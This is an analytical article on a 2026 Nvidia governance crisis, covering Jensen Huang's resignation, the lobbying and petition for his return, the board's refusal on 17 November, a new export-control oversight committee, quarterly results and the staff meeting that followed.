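Another group of backers cared about open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run. According to MIT Technology Review, a significant faction of the supporters were senior people at Hugging Face, a site for sharing such models, and at the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. Huang had become a leading defender of open models in Washington, where critics say that the models lack safeguards and that the most popular ones are Chinese. He had clashed with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, over these questions.

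Supporters of open models say everyone else will be worse off if a few companies control AI. Many of them are also venture capitalists, who make money when the start-ups they invest in build on a free model instead of paying a large AI company. Nvidia has financed so many start-ups and data centres that people in the industry call it "the central bank of AI", so founders and their investors had another reason to stay on good terms with Huang.

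The backers may still have been right about Huang. An investor with a lot of money in Nvidia has good reason to think hard about who should run it. But customers and start-up investors can want things that Nvidia's shareholders don't, such as cheaper chips or a guaranteed place in the queue for them. The directors had more reason to listen to Baker than to Musk about the company's interests.

### The comparison with OpenAI

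*Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) compares Huang's return with that of Sam Altman at OpenAI three years earlier. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and then resign. Altman returned in less than a week, with a mostly new board.

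Huang's supporters wanted roughly the order of events that followed Altman's dismissal. Altman returned before anyone had investigated the dismissal, and agreed to an inquiry by outside lawyers, who reported the following March.

But OpenAI's staff had much more power over their board. More than nine in ten of them signed, compared with perhaps a quarter at Nvidia. In a company of 770 people, colleagues would also soon have noticed the name of someone who didn't work there. The signers threatened to leave, saying they might join Microsoft, which had offered Altman a job and assured OpenAI's employees that it had positions for all of them. If they had gone, the board would have been left running a company with almost no staff.

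News accounts of the "Stand with Jensen" letter describe no threat to resign. Individual employees may have thought about quitting, but the campaign did not ask signers to promise to do so, and no company had offered to hire them all. A mass resignation would also have been harder than at OpenAI, whose researchers could have resumed much of their work on Microsoft's computers. Nvidia's engineers would have had to leave behind its chip designs, its CUDA software and its agreements with manufacturers. Many of them presumably also owned Nvidia shares, which would have lost value if they had resigned together.

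Nvidia's directors could therefore reject the petition without expecting mass resignations, and they did so on 17 November. They reversed their decision six days later, after President Trump called for Huang's return. The petition may have made the reversal easier, because the directors could cite support from staff and shareholders as well as the White House.

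## Whether Huang was seeking to return

By 15 November, three days after he resigned, Huang was probably looking for a way to return to Nvidia. News reports from that week seem to disagree, mainly because some were about Huang, some about his allies and some about the directors.

### The reports from 13 to 16 November

The *Financial Times* published the main report on Huang's intentions on Sunday 15 November, and AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang considering comeback as Nvidia CEO* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of it. Reuters' *Nvidia rules out Huang comeback as campaign for his return grows* (2026) reported the directors' position on Monday, as did a *Washington Post* article relayed in Raw Story's *Nvidia torpedoes Trump-backed push to bring back ex-CEO embroiled in spy scandal* (2026). Stan's *Jensen Huang discusses Nvidia comeback, FT says* (2026) quotes from the letter that Gerstner and Baker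 had sent the board the previous Friday.

| Date | Where it appeared | Source, as described | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Open letter on X | The investors Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker | The board's deliberations should include "the potential return of Jensen Huang" |
| 15 November | *Financial Times* | People familiar with the matter | Huang was considering a comeback and had discussed it with confidants |
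| 15 November | *Financial Times* | One Huang ally | The ally was assembling a "war room" of executives to lobby for Huang, with his support |
| 16 November | Reuters | Three people | The board was not weighing his return |
| 16 November | *Washington Post* | One person familiar with the board | The board was not considering his return |

None of these people said that Huang did not want his job back. The two Monday reports were about the directors, who could refuse to consider him even if he wanted to return, so neither contradicts the Sunday one, although both sound like denials of it.

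The Monday reports may also share a source. One person told Reuters that "the Nvidia board is not considering bringing Jensen back", and the *Washington Post* quoted the same sentence without the word "Nvidia". Either one person spoke to both, or people close to the board had agreed on what to say. The reports should therefore not be counted as four independent sources, but they were right about the board's position, which Jones confirmed on the record the next day.

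Their headlines were slightly overstated, because Nvidia had not yet publicly ruled anything out on Monday. The board's reversal six days later doesn't show that Monday's sources were wrong, since they described what the directors were considering at the time.

Other outlets retold the *Financial Times* article under stronger headlines. IANS (2026) called its article *Former Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in talks over potential comeback*, which would normally mean talks with the company, but the discussions it describes were among close associates. Landymore (2026) called his *Jensen Huang Is Trying to Seize Back Control of Nvidia*, but reported in the text only that Huang was considering a comeback and that his allies were agitating for one. Huang held about 3.6% of the shares, too few to seize control. These articles all relied on the same few people, so someone who read several of them on Monday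 might have thought there was more evidence than there was.

### What Huang's allies were doing

The claim about the "war room" is the best early evidence that Huang was doing more than considering a return. The ally told the *Financial Times* that the group would lobby for his return and seek White House support, and that Huang backed these efforts.

That last claim depends on one anonymous ally, who had a reason to exaggerate. Executives would be more willing to join a campaign if they thought Huang wanted it, and directors would take it more seriously. The ally was also not especially careful, saying that "Everyone that matters in tech outside the frontier labs loves Jensen" (the frontier labs are the companies that build the most advanced AI models). But Huang could have embarrassed the ally by denying that he supported the campaign. Instead, he wrote two days later that he would be honoured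 to return, so the ally was probably telling the truth.

Another person involved in the campaign was less confident, and gave the newspaper the best argument against reinstating Huang. People lobbying for someone don't usually volunteer that, so the remark makes it more likely that the newspaper had reached people who knew how the campaign was going, rather than just enthusiasts.

The organisers of the "Stand with Jensen" petition had said that Huang did not endorse their campaign. This doesn't contradict the ally's account, because Huang could have stayed away from the public petition while supporting the "war room", a group of executives lobbying in private. But the two campaigns shared some members, including Baker, so Huang was perhaps closer to the petition than its organisers suggested.

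*How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a later *Financial Times* account, according to which the lobbying began within hours of the resignation on 12 November. The account names Gerstner and Baker as part of the group, along with the Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick, the Goldman Sachs executive John Underwood and the investor Marc Andreessen. In hindsight, Gerstner and Baker's letter looks like part of the lobbying.

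The campaign started so quickly that Huang's friends may have begun lobbying without him and then persuaded him that he had a chance. By the night of 11 November he had reportedly stopped resisting, which suggests he wasn't planning a comeback. He may also have just been exhausted that night and changed his mind by the morning.

### Huang's post of 17 November

On Tuesday 17 November, before Nvidia's earnings call, Huang posted his first public statement since resigning on social media. He admitted "serious mistakes" in his personal life and described an "outpouring" of support for his return from employees, investors, business partners and customers, The Straits Times reported. He wrote that he would be "honored to answer these calls" if the directors concluded that his return would be best for Nvidia, its investors, its staff and the country, according to AP's *Nvidia Board Closes the Door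 on Jensen Huang’s Return as CEO* (2026).

There had been plenty of calls for Huang to return. Apart from the petition, President Trump had told reporters on Monday that "a lot of people are asking Jensen" and that he thought Huang should go back. That night the owners of Taipei 101, the tallest building in Taiwan, where Huang was born, lit it up with the message "Taiwan Loves Jensen". But if the *Financial Times* source was right, Huang had been supporting some of the people calling for him, so he was partly answering a call he had encouraged.

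Huang's mention of the country is a bit odd. Directors of a Delaware company owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and do not normally ask whether a chief executive would be good for the United States. He was presumably writing for Washington as well as the board. Many of the objections to him were about national security, and the president had just said he would not mind seeing Huang reinstated.

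Journalists described Huang's post differently. Condon and Chan treated it as an offer in *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO*. The Straits Times article did too, but its photo caption said he had "signalled interest". In *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang*, Bond and Ruwitch (2026) kept closer to what he wrote, reporting that he would be honoured to return if the board allowed it.

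The post supports either description because Huang said he was willing but did not directly ask for anything. Journalists would see a signal of interest if they cared most about the condition he attached, and an offer if they cared most about his willingness. The timing may also have mattered, because once Jones had turned Huang down on the earnings call, reporters needed a word for what the board had rejected, and "offer" fits a rejection better than "interest" does.

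"Offer" seems the better word. Huang's condition added little, since he couldn't have become chief executive without the board's approval anyway. If a former employee wrote publicly that she would be honoured to come back whenever her old company wanted her, the company would take that as an offer to return. But the word shouldn't suggest that the two sides were negotiating. News reports of the post mention no terms such as pay, a starting date or what would happen to the board's investigation.

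Huang had good reasons to put it so gently. A public demand would have been humiliating if the board refused, and it would have looked bad from someone the board was still investigating. It could also have put off the large shareholders whose opinion the directors cared about. One institutional investor told Reuters anonymously that they would be wary of Huang's return, and pointed out that Apple and Microsoft had thrived after their visionary chief executives left. Richard Windsor, an independent technology researcher, expected large institutions to oppose Huang's return while the investigations were unresolved, because of the legal risk. Windsor himself thought shareholders would ultimately be better off with Huang, whose relationships with customers and suppliers he considered valuable.

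### The week before the post

The *New York Times* gave a stronger account of Huang's efforts in its report on Nvidia's staff meeting of 18 November. According to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美媒披露英伟达员工大会细节* (2026), the newspaper reported that Huang and his supporters had been pushing over the past week for his return to the company's leadership. In that summary, the newspaper does not attribute the statement to anyone.

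If this is right, the post was the public part of an effort that began around the day he resigned. This fits the later report that his allies started lobbying within hours.

The *New York Times* account that Huang and his supporters had been pushing for his return for a week fits less well with the report of 15 November that he was "considering" a comeback, which suggests he had not quite decided. This is the only real disagreement among the reports about Huang himself, and it is fairly small. The *New York Times* described what Huang and his supporters had done together, which would be accurate even if the supporters started on Thursday and he joined them at the weekend. The *Financial Times* source who said that Huang backed the lobbying also thought he was doing more than considering a comeback.

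Most likely, Huang's allies began lobbying for his return on 12 November, he was backing them by 15 November, and he said publicly on 17 November that he wanted to return. The evidence that he backed them by 15 November is the weakest, because it comes from the anonymous ally.

It is unclear whether Huang himself contacted any of the directors before 17 November. It would not have been improper for him or his friends to lobby the board, but a personal appeal from him would have put the directors in an awkward position because they were overseeing an investigation of him. Nvidia later mentioned a series of meetings between Huang and the board, but those may all have taken place after the board refused to reinstate him.

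Huang's contacts with the government don't settle the question either. Stanciuc reports that one ally set up a 45-minute call between Huang and Vice President JD Vance. The call was probably on the weekend of 21 and 22 November, when Trump spoke to Huang and Vance also spoke to Huang at Trump's request. By then Huang had already said publicly that he was willing to return, so the call is weak evidence of what he was doing the week before. His representatives declined to comment to the *New York Times* for its account of those contacts.

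Even a report that Huang was only considering a comeback could make the board's search for a chief executive harder. The *Financial Times* had reported a few days earlier that Nvidia's directors had approached Rene Haas, the chief executive of the British chip company Arm, as a possible successor. Any candidate would have to think about taking over from a founder who was still popular with many of the staff, had the president's sympathy and wanted the job himself. A candidate might well wait to see what happened, or ask for a lot of money. Reuters reported that the uncertainty had complicated the search. Huang could therefore put some pressure on the directors without speaking to them, by letting it be known that he was available.

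### His testimony in December

Huang had two chances to explain this to Congress, in his House interview on 1 December and at the Senate hearing on 3 December. Neither committee had called him mainly to discuss how he lost and regained his job. The senators titled their hearing "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls", according to Hendrix.

The best-known answers from the House interview concern Alice Huang, chip smuggling and his security clearance, and do not bear on the November reports about a comeback. The evidence that he sought to return therefore comes mainly from his own post and people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

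The full House transcript is the most likely place to find Huang's own account of why he resigned and of any contact he had with directors or the president about returning. CBS News published it as *Read the full transcript of Jensen Huang's closed-door interview with House committees* (2026). Huang had resigned less than three weeks before the interview, so he would have had little basis for claiming not to remember these events.

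## The board's refusal on 17 November

On Monday 16 November, people close to Nvidia's board told Reuters and the *Washington Post* that the directors were not considering Huang's return. The next day, Huang publicly offered to come back. A few hours later Harvey Jones, the chairman, turned him down on the company's quarterly earnings call.

If Monday's reports were right, the directors had decided before Huang made his offer, which would explain how Jones could answer so fast. Nvidia's bylaws require 24 hours' notice of a board meeting, although the directors may already have planned one for the day of the results.

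### What Jones said

Jones spoke first on the call. He said the board had "unanimously accepted his resignation and does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", then handed over to Colette Kress, the interim chief executive.

An earnings call was a sensible place for this announcement. US securities rules forbid listed companies from giving important news to some investors before others, and anyone can listen to Nvidia's calls. By raising the subject himself, Jones also made it harder for analysts to spend the call asking about it.

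Many headlines made the refusal sound final, including Global News' *Nvidia slams the door on former CEO amid blowout earnings report* (2026). The Straits Times stayed closer to Jones's words, writing that he had put the idea to rest "for now". Jones described what the board intended that day and did not rule out Huang's return in the future.

Lawyers have a reason to prefer this kind of wording. Investors can sue over false statements, but a statement of intention is generally false only if the speaker did not have that intention at the time. If the board had flatly promised that Huang would never return, investors who relied on the promise would have had a stronger case once he was reinstated on 23 November.

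Jones used "unanimously" only about accepting the resignation. He did not say that all ten remaining directors opposed Huang's return, or that they had voted on it. Directors can more easily agree to accept a resignation, since a board can hardly force a chief executive to stay. They may also have been united against Huang's return, but he needed six votes to rejoin the board less than a week later, so at least six of them must have changed their minds or already been open to it.

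Jones gave no reason for refusing to reinstate Huang, but he did explain the resignation, which the board had not done on 12 November. *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Jones as saying that Huang had "voluntarily resigned" after it came out that his personal behaviour was "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms".

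The chairman was publicly accusing Company A's founder of conduct that did not meet the company's own rules, but he did not specify the behaviour. The code's warning about conflicts of interest would cover a relationship with a subordinate or with an executive whose company bought billions of dollars' worth of Company A's chips.

Jones did not say that Huang had lied to the board, or that he had lost his job because of the espionage claims. Jones's explanation therefore supports the view that the directors parted with Huang mainly over his personal conduct. The support is not strong, because with several investigations under way, a chairman would probably give only the least damaging true reason.

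The organisers of the "Stand with Jensen" petition had asked the board to explain its concerns publicly and give its evidence. Jones explained the concerns briefly but gave no evidence.

### The questions nobody asked

Jones said the company would not take questions about Huang's resignation or the investigation. Lichtenberg counted eight analysts who each asked one question, and none challenged the restriction.

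Vivek Arya of Bank of America came closest, asking about the leadership transition and whether Nvidia could keep its staff. Kress acknowledged "diverse opinions" among employees but said the business was running as usual. Other analysts asked about profit margins, the financing Nvidia provides and the outlook for the following year.

The analysts had little to gain from pressing Jones. Anyone who did would have used their only question on something he had just refused to discuss, and analysts also need good relations with the companies they cover. But because none of them pressed him, the directors did not have to defend their decision to investors. The next people with a chance to question Jones were Nvidia's employees, at a meeting the following day.

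Analysts also did not ask about a *Wall Street Journal* report, published that day, that the Securities and Exchange Commission was opening a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors.

Lichtenberg thinks the most important omission was Singapore, where Megaspeed is based. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia attributed $10.2 billion of sales, or 22% of its revenue, to customers it billed there. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and that it almost always shipped the products elsewhere. It also said that more than 99% of the revenue from export-controlled data-centre chips billed to Singapore came from orders by US-based customers. From the next quarter, Nvidia reported revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead and no longer listed Singapore.

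These figures are less suspicious than they look, because an American cloud company can receive its bill in Singapore and install the machines in Texas. But they are of little use for assessing Megaspeed, because Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, partway through the quarter in question. An analyst could usefully have asked for the same breakdown for 2023 and 2024, when Megaspeed was still buying.

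### The search for a successor

Jones said on the call that the board had hired a search firm to find a permanent chief executive. He also said the directors had full confidence in Kress in the meantime, according to *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return, sets up oversight committee* (Barua, 2026).

The directors wanted to appoint someone "as quickly as possible", Jones said, "but we won't expedite the CEO before finding exactly the right person". He also promised a "thorough" search, according to the longer quotation in The Express Tribune's *Nvidia board rules out reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). He gave no deadline.

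He was right not to give a date. A search firm usually draws up a list, approaches people in confidence and checks their records before the directors interview a few of them. Intel took about seven months to replace Brian Krzanich in 2018 and 2019, and BP took about four to replace Bernard Looney. Naming a date would also have weakened the board's position in negotiations, because any candidate could have waited until the date was close.

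Jones gave one hint about the kind of person the board wanted. Speaking of the national security questions around Nvidia, he said the new chief executive would "have to navigate those waters very carefully". That requirement could have counted for or against Huang. He knew the president better than any likely rival did, but the board was still investigating whether he had been the target of a foreign intelligence operation.

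The unhurried search also helped Huang, though the directors presumably didn't intend it to. Jones had no successor to name, and while the job had only a temporary holder, the board could give it back to Huang in a day. Reversing the refusal would have been much harder once a successor had signed a contract, because the company would have had to break the contract, pay for doing so, and probably suffer a second public humiliation.

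### The committee on national security and export controls

Earlier on 17 November, Nvidia announced that its board had created a permanent, three-member National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Suzanne Nora Johnson, a former vice-chair of Goldman Sachs, leads it. The other members are Stephen Neal, a lawyer who used to run the firm Cooley, and John Dabiri, an engineering professor at Caltech.

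Johnson was a good choice in that she has no past decisions about Megaspeed to defend, since she joined the board in July 2026, a year after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Neal and Dabiri were directors while Nvidia was supplying Megaspeed. None of the three made their career in export controls, and the committee is to hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance.

The committee oversees Nvidia's national security policies, its compliance with export controls and the risks of its international trade. It must meet at least four times a year, partly without management present. The committee that previously covered trade compliance had met only three times in a year.

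The change in reporting lines is probably more important than the number of meetings. Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on daily business. If compliance staff report only to executives, an executive who dislikes their findings can keep those findings from the board. Now an employee with doubts about a large customer can take them to the directors, even if the chief executive is friendly with that customer.

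How well this works will depend on whether employees feel able to use it. The chief executive still manages them from day to day. That was Kress under the announcement, and has presumably been Huang since 23 November. The committee's announced duties also did not include finding out what had gone wrong in the past, and the announcement did not mention Huang or Megaspeed.

Nvidia announced the committee and the refusal separately, though news reports often present them as one package. The Next Web published Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia's board sets up an export control committee after Huang's exit*, about eleven hours before Jones spoke on the call. The committee was therefore not a last-minute response to analysts or a consolation for Huang's supporters.

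Nvidia said it wanted to work more closely with the government and show high standards of oversight. Jones also told investors that the committee would "enhance our engagement with the U.S. government, including all relevant agencies".

There were more specific reasons to announce the committee that day, although the board did not give them. Nvidia was about to hold its first earnings call since Huang left, and Jones could point to the committee if anyone asked about smuggling. *Nvidia adds board oversight of national security and export compliance* (Betz, 2026) links the committee to the leadership turmoil and to tighter US restrictions on chips, the newest of which was due to take effect two days later. The Commerce and Justice departments had also just confirmed the criminal investigation of Megaspeed. The committee would also help the directors show that they were meeting their duty of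 oversight under Delaware law.

The committee slightly weakened the case for keeping Huang out. If the directors were mainly worried that nobody independent was watching Nvidia's exports, they had now dealt with much of that problem, whoever was chief executive.

### What the results could prove

Nvidia's results were very good, and its written earnings statement did not mention Huang's departure. These are some of the main figures that Nvidia published:

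| | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $57.0 billion | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Operating income | $36.0 billion | $63.7 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Earnings per share | $1.30 | $2.46 | $2.70 |

Revenue was about $7 billion higher than analysts had expected. The Straits Times compares earnings of $2.70 a share with an expected $2.48, but analysts usually forecast adjusted earnings, which leave out some unusual gains and costs. Nvidia's adjusted earnings were $2.68 a share, which is probably the fairer figure to compare and is about 8% above the forecast. Nvidia's shares rose by about 5% in after-hours trading.

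Huang's supporters could fairly credit him with these results. The quarter ended on 25 October, 18 days before he resigned, and reflected products and supply deals from years of his leadership. His supporters could also argue that a board should be slow to part with someone who produces such results.

The directors could answer that they were choosing a chief executive for the years ahead, and that Nvidia had good prospects without Huang. Kerravala (2026) makes the best version of this argument in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. He accepts that the quarter's results cannot settle the matter, but thinks the company's forecasts can. Management raised its expected growth for the financial year beginning in early 2027 from 70% to roughly 75%. The largest cloud companies had put Vera Rubin systems into operation in about a month, half the time the previous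 generation took. Nvidia had also planned its products through 2028, and Kress said its supply agreements ran to the end of the decade.

Kress's statement about supply partly answers Elon Musk's warning that many of Huang's supply deals were only handshakes. She also said that customers, suppliers and partners were "100% behind us", and that the leaders of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, were visiting Nvidia's offices that week. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang*, identifies her message of "We've got this" as the call's theme and notes that she had to project confidence hours after Huang offered to return.

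Kerravala gives the forecasts a little too much weight. They show that customers did not cancel orders in the first five days, but customers had placed most of those orders while Huang was in charge, and they had few other places to buy so many chips. A supplier's visit could signal concern as easily as support. The forecasts do count against the more alarming prediction that Nvidia would quickly collapse.

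He is more persuasive when he says the company had yet to show who would decide its future direction. The results made it safe for the board to wait a few months, but they could not show whether Nvidia would be better off without Huang in 2031.

### Whether the directors were right to refuse

Jones explained only the resignation, so reporters and governance experts had to work out why the board would not take Huang back. Of the several reasons they attributed to the directors, the closest to anything Jones said is that a company with 42,000 employees will find it hard to enforce its code of conduct if the chief executive can break it, resign and return within a week.

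Supporters such as the Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick thought Huang's errors were not serious enough for that, and they could point out that Nvidia's code does not ban relationships outright. That defence is reasonable for an employee in a relationship with a colleague of equal rank, but much weaker for a chief executive who reportedly had one with someone he managed.

Another likely reason is Huang's reported lack of candour about Alice Huang, although this is an inference because no director has publicly given it. Directors see little of a company themselves, so they depend on what its chief executive tells them, including about customers such as Megaspeed.

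President Trump answered that Huang had "learnt a big lesson". Huang wrote that morning that he owned his mistakes "completely" and would cooperate with the board's investigation. But his apology of 8 November had also sounded complete, and within four days news organisations had reported two further relationships. People sometimes become more honest after being caught, but the directors had good reason to want more than another apology.

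The unfinished investigations gave them a stronger reason to wait. Joon H. Kim had been investigating for the board for only a week, and his interviews with staff would have been harder with Huang back in charge. Barua also relays a *Financial Times* report that Huang's daughter, who works in marketing at Nvidia, helped to shape the company's public response to questions about Megaspeed. Her involvement may have been proper, but it would have made some of those interviews even more awkward. The board did not cite any of this as its reason for refusing.

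The petition's organisers drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty and wanted Huang in charge until the facts were known. The investors Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker had asked the board only to keep his return possible and not to hurry.

Gerstner and Baker were right about this. An unfinished investigation is a reason to delay a decision about Huang, but it does not justify deciding against him. Jones could have said that the board would not consider Huang's return until Kim had reported. This would have protected the investigation just as well and committed the directors to hearing the findings before they brought him back. The directors had no public standard for changing their minds because they refused without giving a condition.

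The directors may have avoided a condition because of the search, since few good candidates would compete for a job that the founder might get back in the spring. If so, they put recruitment ahead of fairness to Huang.

Legal risk probably mattered too, although this is again an inference. If the directors had rehired Huang and Kim had then found something worse, shareholders could have accused them of ignoring an obvious warning. His supporters could reply that the lawsuits already filed concerned events before his departure, so keeping him out would not end them, and that Nvidia can easily afford such suits. The $290 million settlement over its statements in 2017 and 2018 is less than six hours' revenue at the rate of autumn 2026. These arguments hold for shareholder suits, but the government can punish export violations by restricting a company's exports, which would cost Nvidia far more.

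Congress gave the directors a further reason for caution. Also on 17 November, the chairmen of three House committees said they looked forward to hearing from Huang and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, about "their roles in a potential breach of our national security". If Huang were chief executive again, any failure to answer questions under oath would reflect on Nvidia, rather than embarrassing mainly him. He would also have to prepare his testimony while running the company.

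Huang had agreed to be questioned whether or not he got his job back, so refusing to reinstate him would not spare Nvidia the hearings. Reinstatement might have helped him give Congress better answers, because a serving chief executive can consult staff and documents more easily than a former one. But it would also have let him discuss the evidence with employees whom the board's investigators might want to question.

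The directors were right not to reinstate Huang immediately, given what they knew that Tuesday. Nvidia was in no danger of collapse, Kress could run it for several months, and they might soon learn from the investigation whether they could trust him. The case for ruling out his return altogether was much weaker, and Jones did not try to make it.

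## The staff meeting of 18 November

The day after Jones turned Huang down in front of investors, he repeated the refusal to Nvidia's employees at their first all-hands meeting since Huang's departure. They had waited six days for the meeting.

### Kress's email and the wait

Employees received two emails on 12 November. In the first, Jones told them that Huang had resigned and that Kress would run the company during the search for a successor. In the second, Kress called the staff Nvidia's "greatest strength" and said leadership would tell them more in the coming days. Kanchwala (2026) points out in *'An Extraordinarily Difficult Period'* that neither email mentioned the allegations about Huang.

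Kress set the meeting for 9 a.m. on 18 November. Several communications experts thought this left a shaken workforce waiting too long, according to *Nvidia staff wait 6 days for an all-hands after Jensen Huang's exit* (Lake, 2026). One said Kress should have spoken sooner, even if she had not yet sorted everything out.

The date was normal for Nvidia, which usually holds an all-hands meeting on the morning after its quarterly results, according to VnExpress' *CEO tạm quyền Nvidia kêu gọi nhân viên 'tiến về phía trước'* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of CNBC's reporting. Kress could hardly have told tens of thousands of people how the business was doing before the results came out, because somebody would have leaked it. But the experts had a point, because she could have held a short meeting on 13 November to say who was in charge and what would happen next.

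Before Huang resigned, employees were already commenting on a post in an internal suggestion box, and many asked the board to consider their views before deciding his future. Lilly (2026), crediting WIRED, which had reviewed internal correspondence, reports in *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments* that the post had drawn more than 1,600 comments by 13 November, many of them calling for his return. The public petition started the same day. By the time Kress spoke to staff, Jones had already given investors the board's answer on an earnings call, so employees could have learned it there before anyone told them in person.

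### How the meeting became public

Kress led the meeting at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, California, and the company streamed it live. The *New York Times* reviewed the video. The Taiwanese article *輝達全員會議曝光！12月提前加薪發股票 接班危機下仍要擴張AI版圖* (曾, 2026) reports that Business Insider obtained a recording, and it also draws on WIRED's *Inside Nvidia's First All-Hands Without Jensen Huang as CEO*. CNBC relied on unnamed people, including an attendee.

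The recording is much better evidence than the public has for most of the Huang affair, and it leaves little doubt about what the executives said. It is harder to know what employees thought, because the recording picks up applause in the room but not the reactions of people watching at their desks.

### 700 questions

Employees had sent in about 700 questions beforehand. According to WIRED, Kress told the meeting that the most common subject was pay, followed by requests for more openness from the board. Huang's return was not in the top two, though many of the people asking for openness presumably wanted to know why he had gone.

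Huang normally answered employees' questions at these meetings, but the executives took none on 18 November, VnExpress reports. Analysts had been able to question Kress about the business the day before. Kress responded to the most common concern by talking about pay near the start. The request for openness got much less of a response, since the published accounts of the meeting contain nothing new about Joon H. Kim's investigation or the board's reasons for refusing Huang.

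### The December pay rises

Kress promised that pay rises and additional shares would arrive in December, rather than after the annual review in March, when Nvidia normally awards them. Freedman (2026), in *Nvidia promises employee pay raises, equity before December to quell unrest*, puts the awards slightly earlier, but the other reports agree on December. Kress said the company wanted to look after everyone and did not want staff to worry about their pay, according to a short report by Hong Kong's now財經, *輝達臨時CEO承諾為員工提供加薪及股權激勵* (2026).

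Staff had reason to worry because Nvidia pays them partly in shares, and the shares were 37% below their peak of the past year. Technology companies typically promise a new employee a fixed number of shares and hand them over in instalments, often over four years. The shares "vest" when the employee receives them, and an employee who resigns loses any that have not vested.

As an illustration, take an engineer with a salary of $200,000 who joined when the share price was $200. Her employer promised her shares then worth $400,000, which is 2,000 shares, or 500 a year. These are invented round numbers, apart from the 37% fall in the price. After her first year, her position would look like this:

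| | At $200 a share | At $126 a share |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 shares she receives for the year | $100,000 | $63,000 |
| Salary plus those shares | $300,000 | $263,000 |
| The 1,500 shares she would lose by resigning | $300,000 | $189,000 |

Her income for the year is 12% lower, although her salary has not changed. She also has less reason to stay, because a rival would now have to offer her only $189,000 to replace the shares she would leave behind, compared with $300,000 before the shares fell.

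With a new grant, she would again lose a lot of money by leaving. Suppose her employer awards her another $100,000 of shares at the lower price. She is promised about 794 shares, which will be worth nearly $159,000 if the price returns to $200. If the company had waited and the price had recovered by March, $100,000 would have bought only 500 shares. An early grant therefore gives staff more to gain from a recovery, and it reaches them while recruiters are calling.

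The fall in the share price hurt recent recruits most. Unlike this engineer, employees with grants from early 2023 were still far ahead, because the shares cost roughly $20 then, after adjusting for a later split.

Nvidia did not disclose the value of the December awards or how long they would take to vest, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Moves Pay Reviews to December After Jensen Huang’s Exit* (2026). Kress may have only moved the usual March awards forward, in which case the pay rises were worth little extra. On a salary of $200,000, getting a 5% rise three months early is worth $2,500. Getting the shares early could be worth more, depending on the share price and the vesting terms.

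Kress evidently took the risk of losing employees seriously. On the earnings call she had described stabilising the workforce as "probably the most important thing" under consideration. One employee told Business Insider that higher pay was a short-term incentive and might not secure lasting loyalty. That seems right, since extra shares give employees a reason to stay only until the shares vest or a competitor offers to replace them.

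### Assurances about the business

Kress said that Nvidia's ambitions and its commitments to customers, partners and shareholders would not change. She then had senior managers explain how their parts of the business would carry on, which also showed employees how many people besides Huang ran the company.

Ian Buck, who leads the data-centre business, said the design and manufacturing plans for the next generations of AI chips were unaffected. He is often mentioned as a possible future chief executive, according to The Korea Daily's *Nvidia — First All-Hands Meeting Confirms Post-Jensen Huang Strategy* (2026). Andrew Bell, a senior engineer, described a plan to sell equipment in units of eight racks from 2027. Nvidia eventually wants to sell whole AI data centres.

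Dwight Diercks, who runs software engineering, said the company would keep supporting open models and would still buy Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, for $12.9 billion. Nvidia had announced the deal in September and expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval. The petition's backers included senior people at Hugging Face, who had a direct interest in who ran Nvidia.

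Two other executives addressed the fear that Nvidia's business depended on Huang's personal connections. Debora Shoquist, the head of operations, said that the company's relationships with suppliers did not depend on him alone. Nick Parker, who oversees business with customers, said that some customers had got in touch to offer support, and that more executives would help look after them.

Buck's assurance is the easiest to believe, because teams of engineers had been working on those chips for years. Parker's plan was sensible, but it would take time. A customer used to calling Huang about a late delivery would want to know whether the new contact could move the order up the queue.

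### What Jones and Malachowsky said about Huang

Jones told staff that Huang had contributed enormously to Nvidia and that their long friendship had made the board's recent decisions especially hard. But the board would not bring him back. Jones called Huang one of a kind and said it would be unrealistic to look for another like him. The board wanted someone with engineering experience, strategic judgement, a strong business record and a good fit with Nvidia's culture. Jones invited employees to suggest candidates.

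He may have meant this as a friendly gesture, but many of those employees had already suggested Huang. An employee also told CNBC that some managers disagreed with Jones, and asked why he was being so definite while the investigation was still open. This was a fair question, because the board could have waited for Kim to finish.

Chris Malachowsky, who founded Nvidia with Huang and Curtis Priem, was more openly critical. According to 凤凰网's summary of the *New York Times* report, he choked up as he recalled the values the three founders had agreed on at the start:

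- holding themselves to the highest standards;
- honesty;
- constant innovation;
- frank communication.

Malachowsky said that the recent breach of the company's core standards had deeply disturbed him. The Korea Daily adds that he accused Huang of violating the first of the four values, which concerns high standards, so he did not necessarily mean that Huang had lied. Still, two of the values concern telling the truth, and much of his audience would have read that Huang had denied the affair with Alice Huang for about a year.

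Malachowsky's criticism probably counted for more with employees than the chairman's. Jones represented a board that many of them blamed for Huang's departure, whereas Malachowsky had helped to build the company and had known Huang for more than three decades. He urged them to keep Nvidia's culture and said the company could get through its difficulties.

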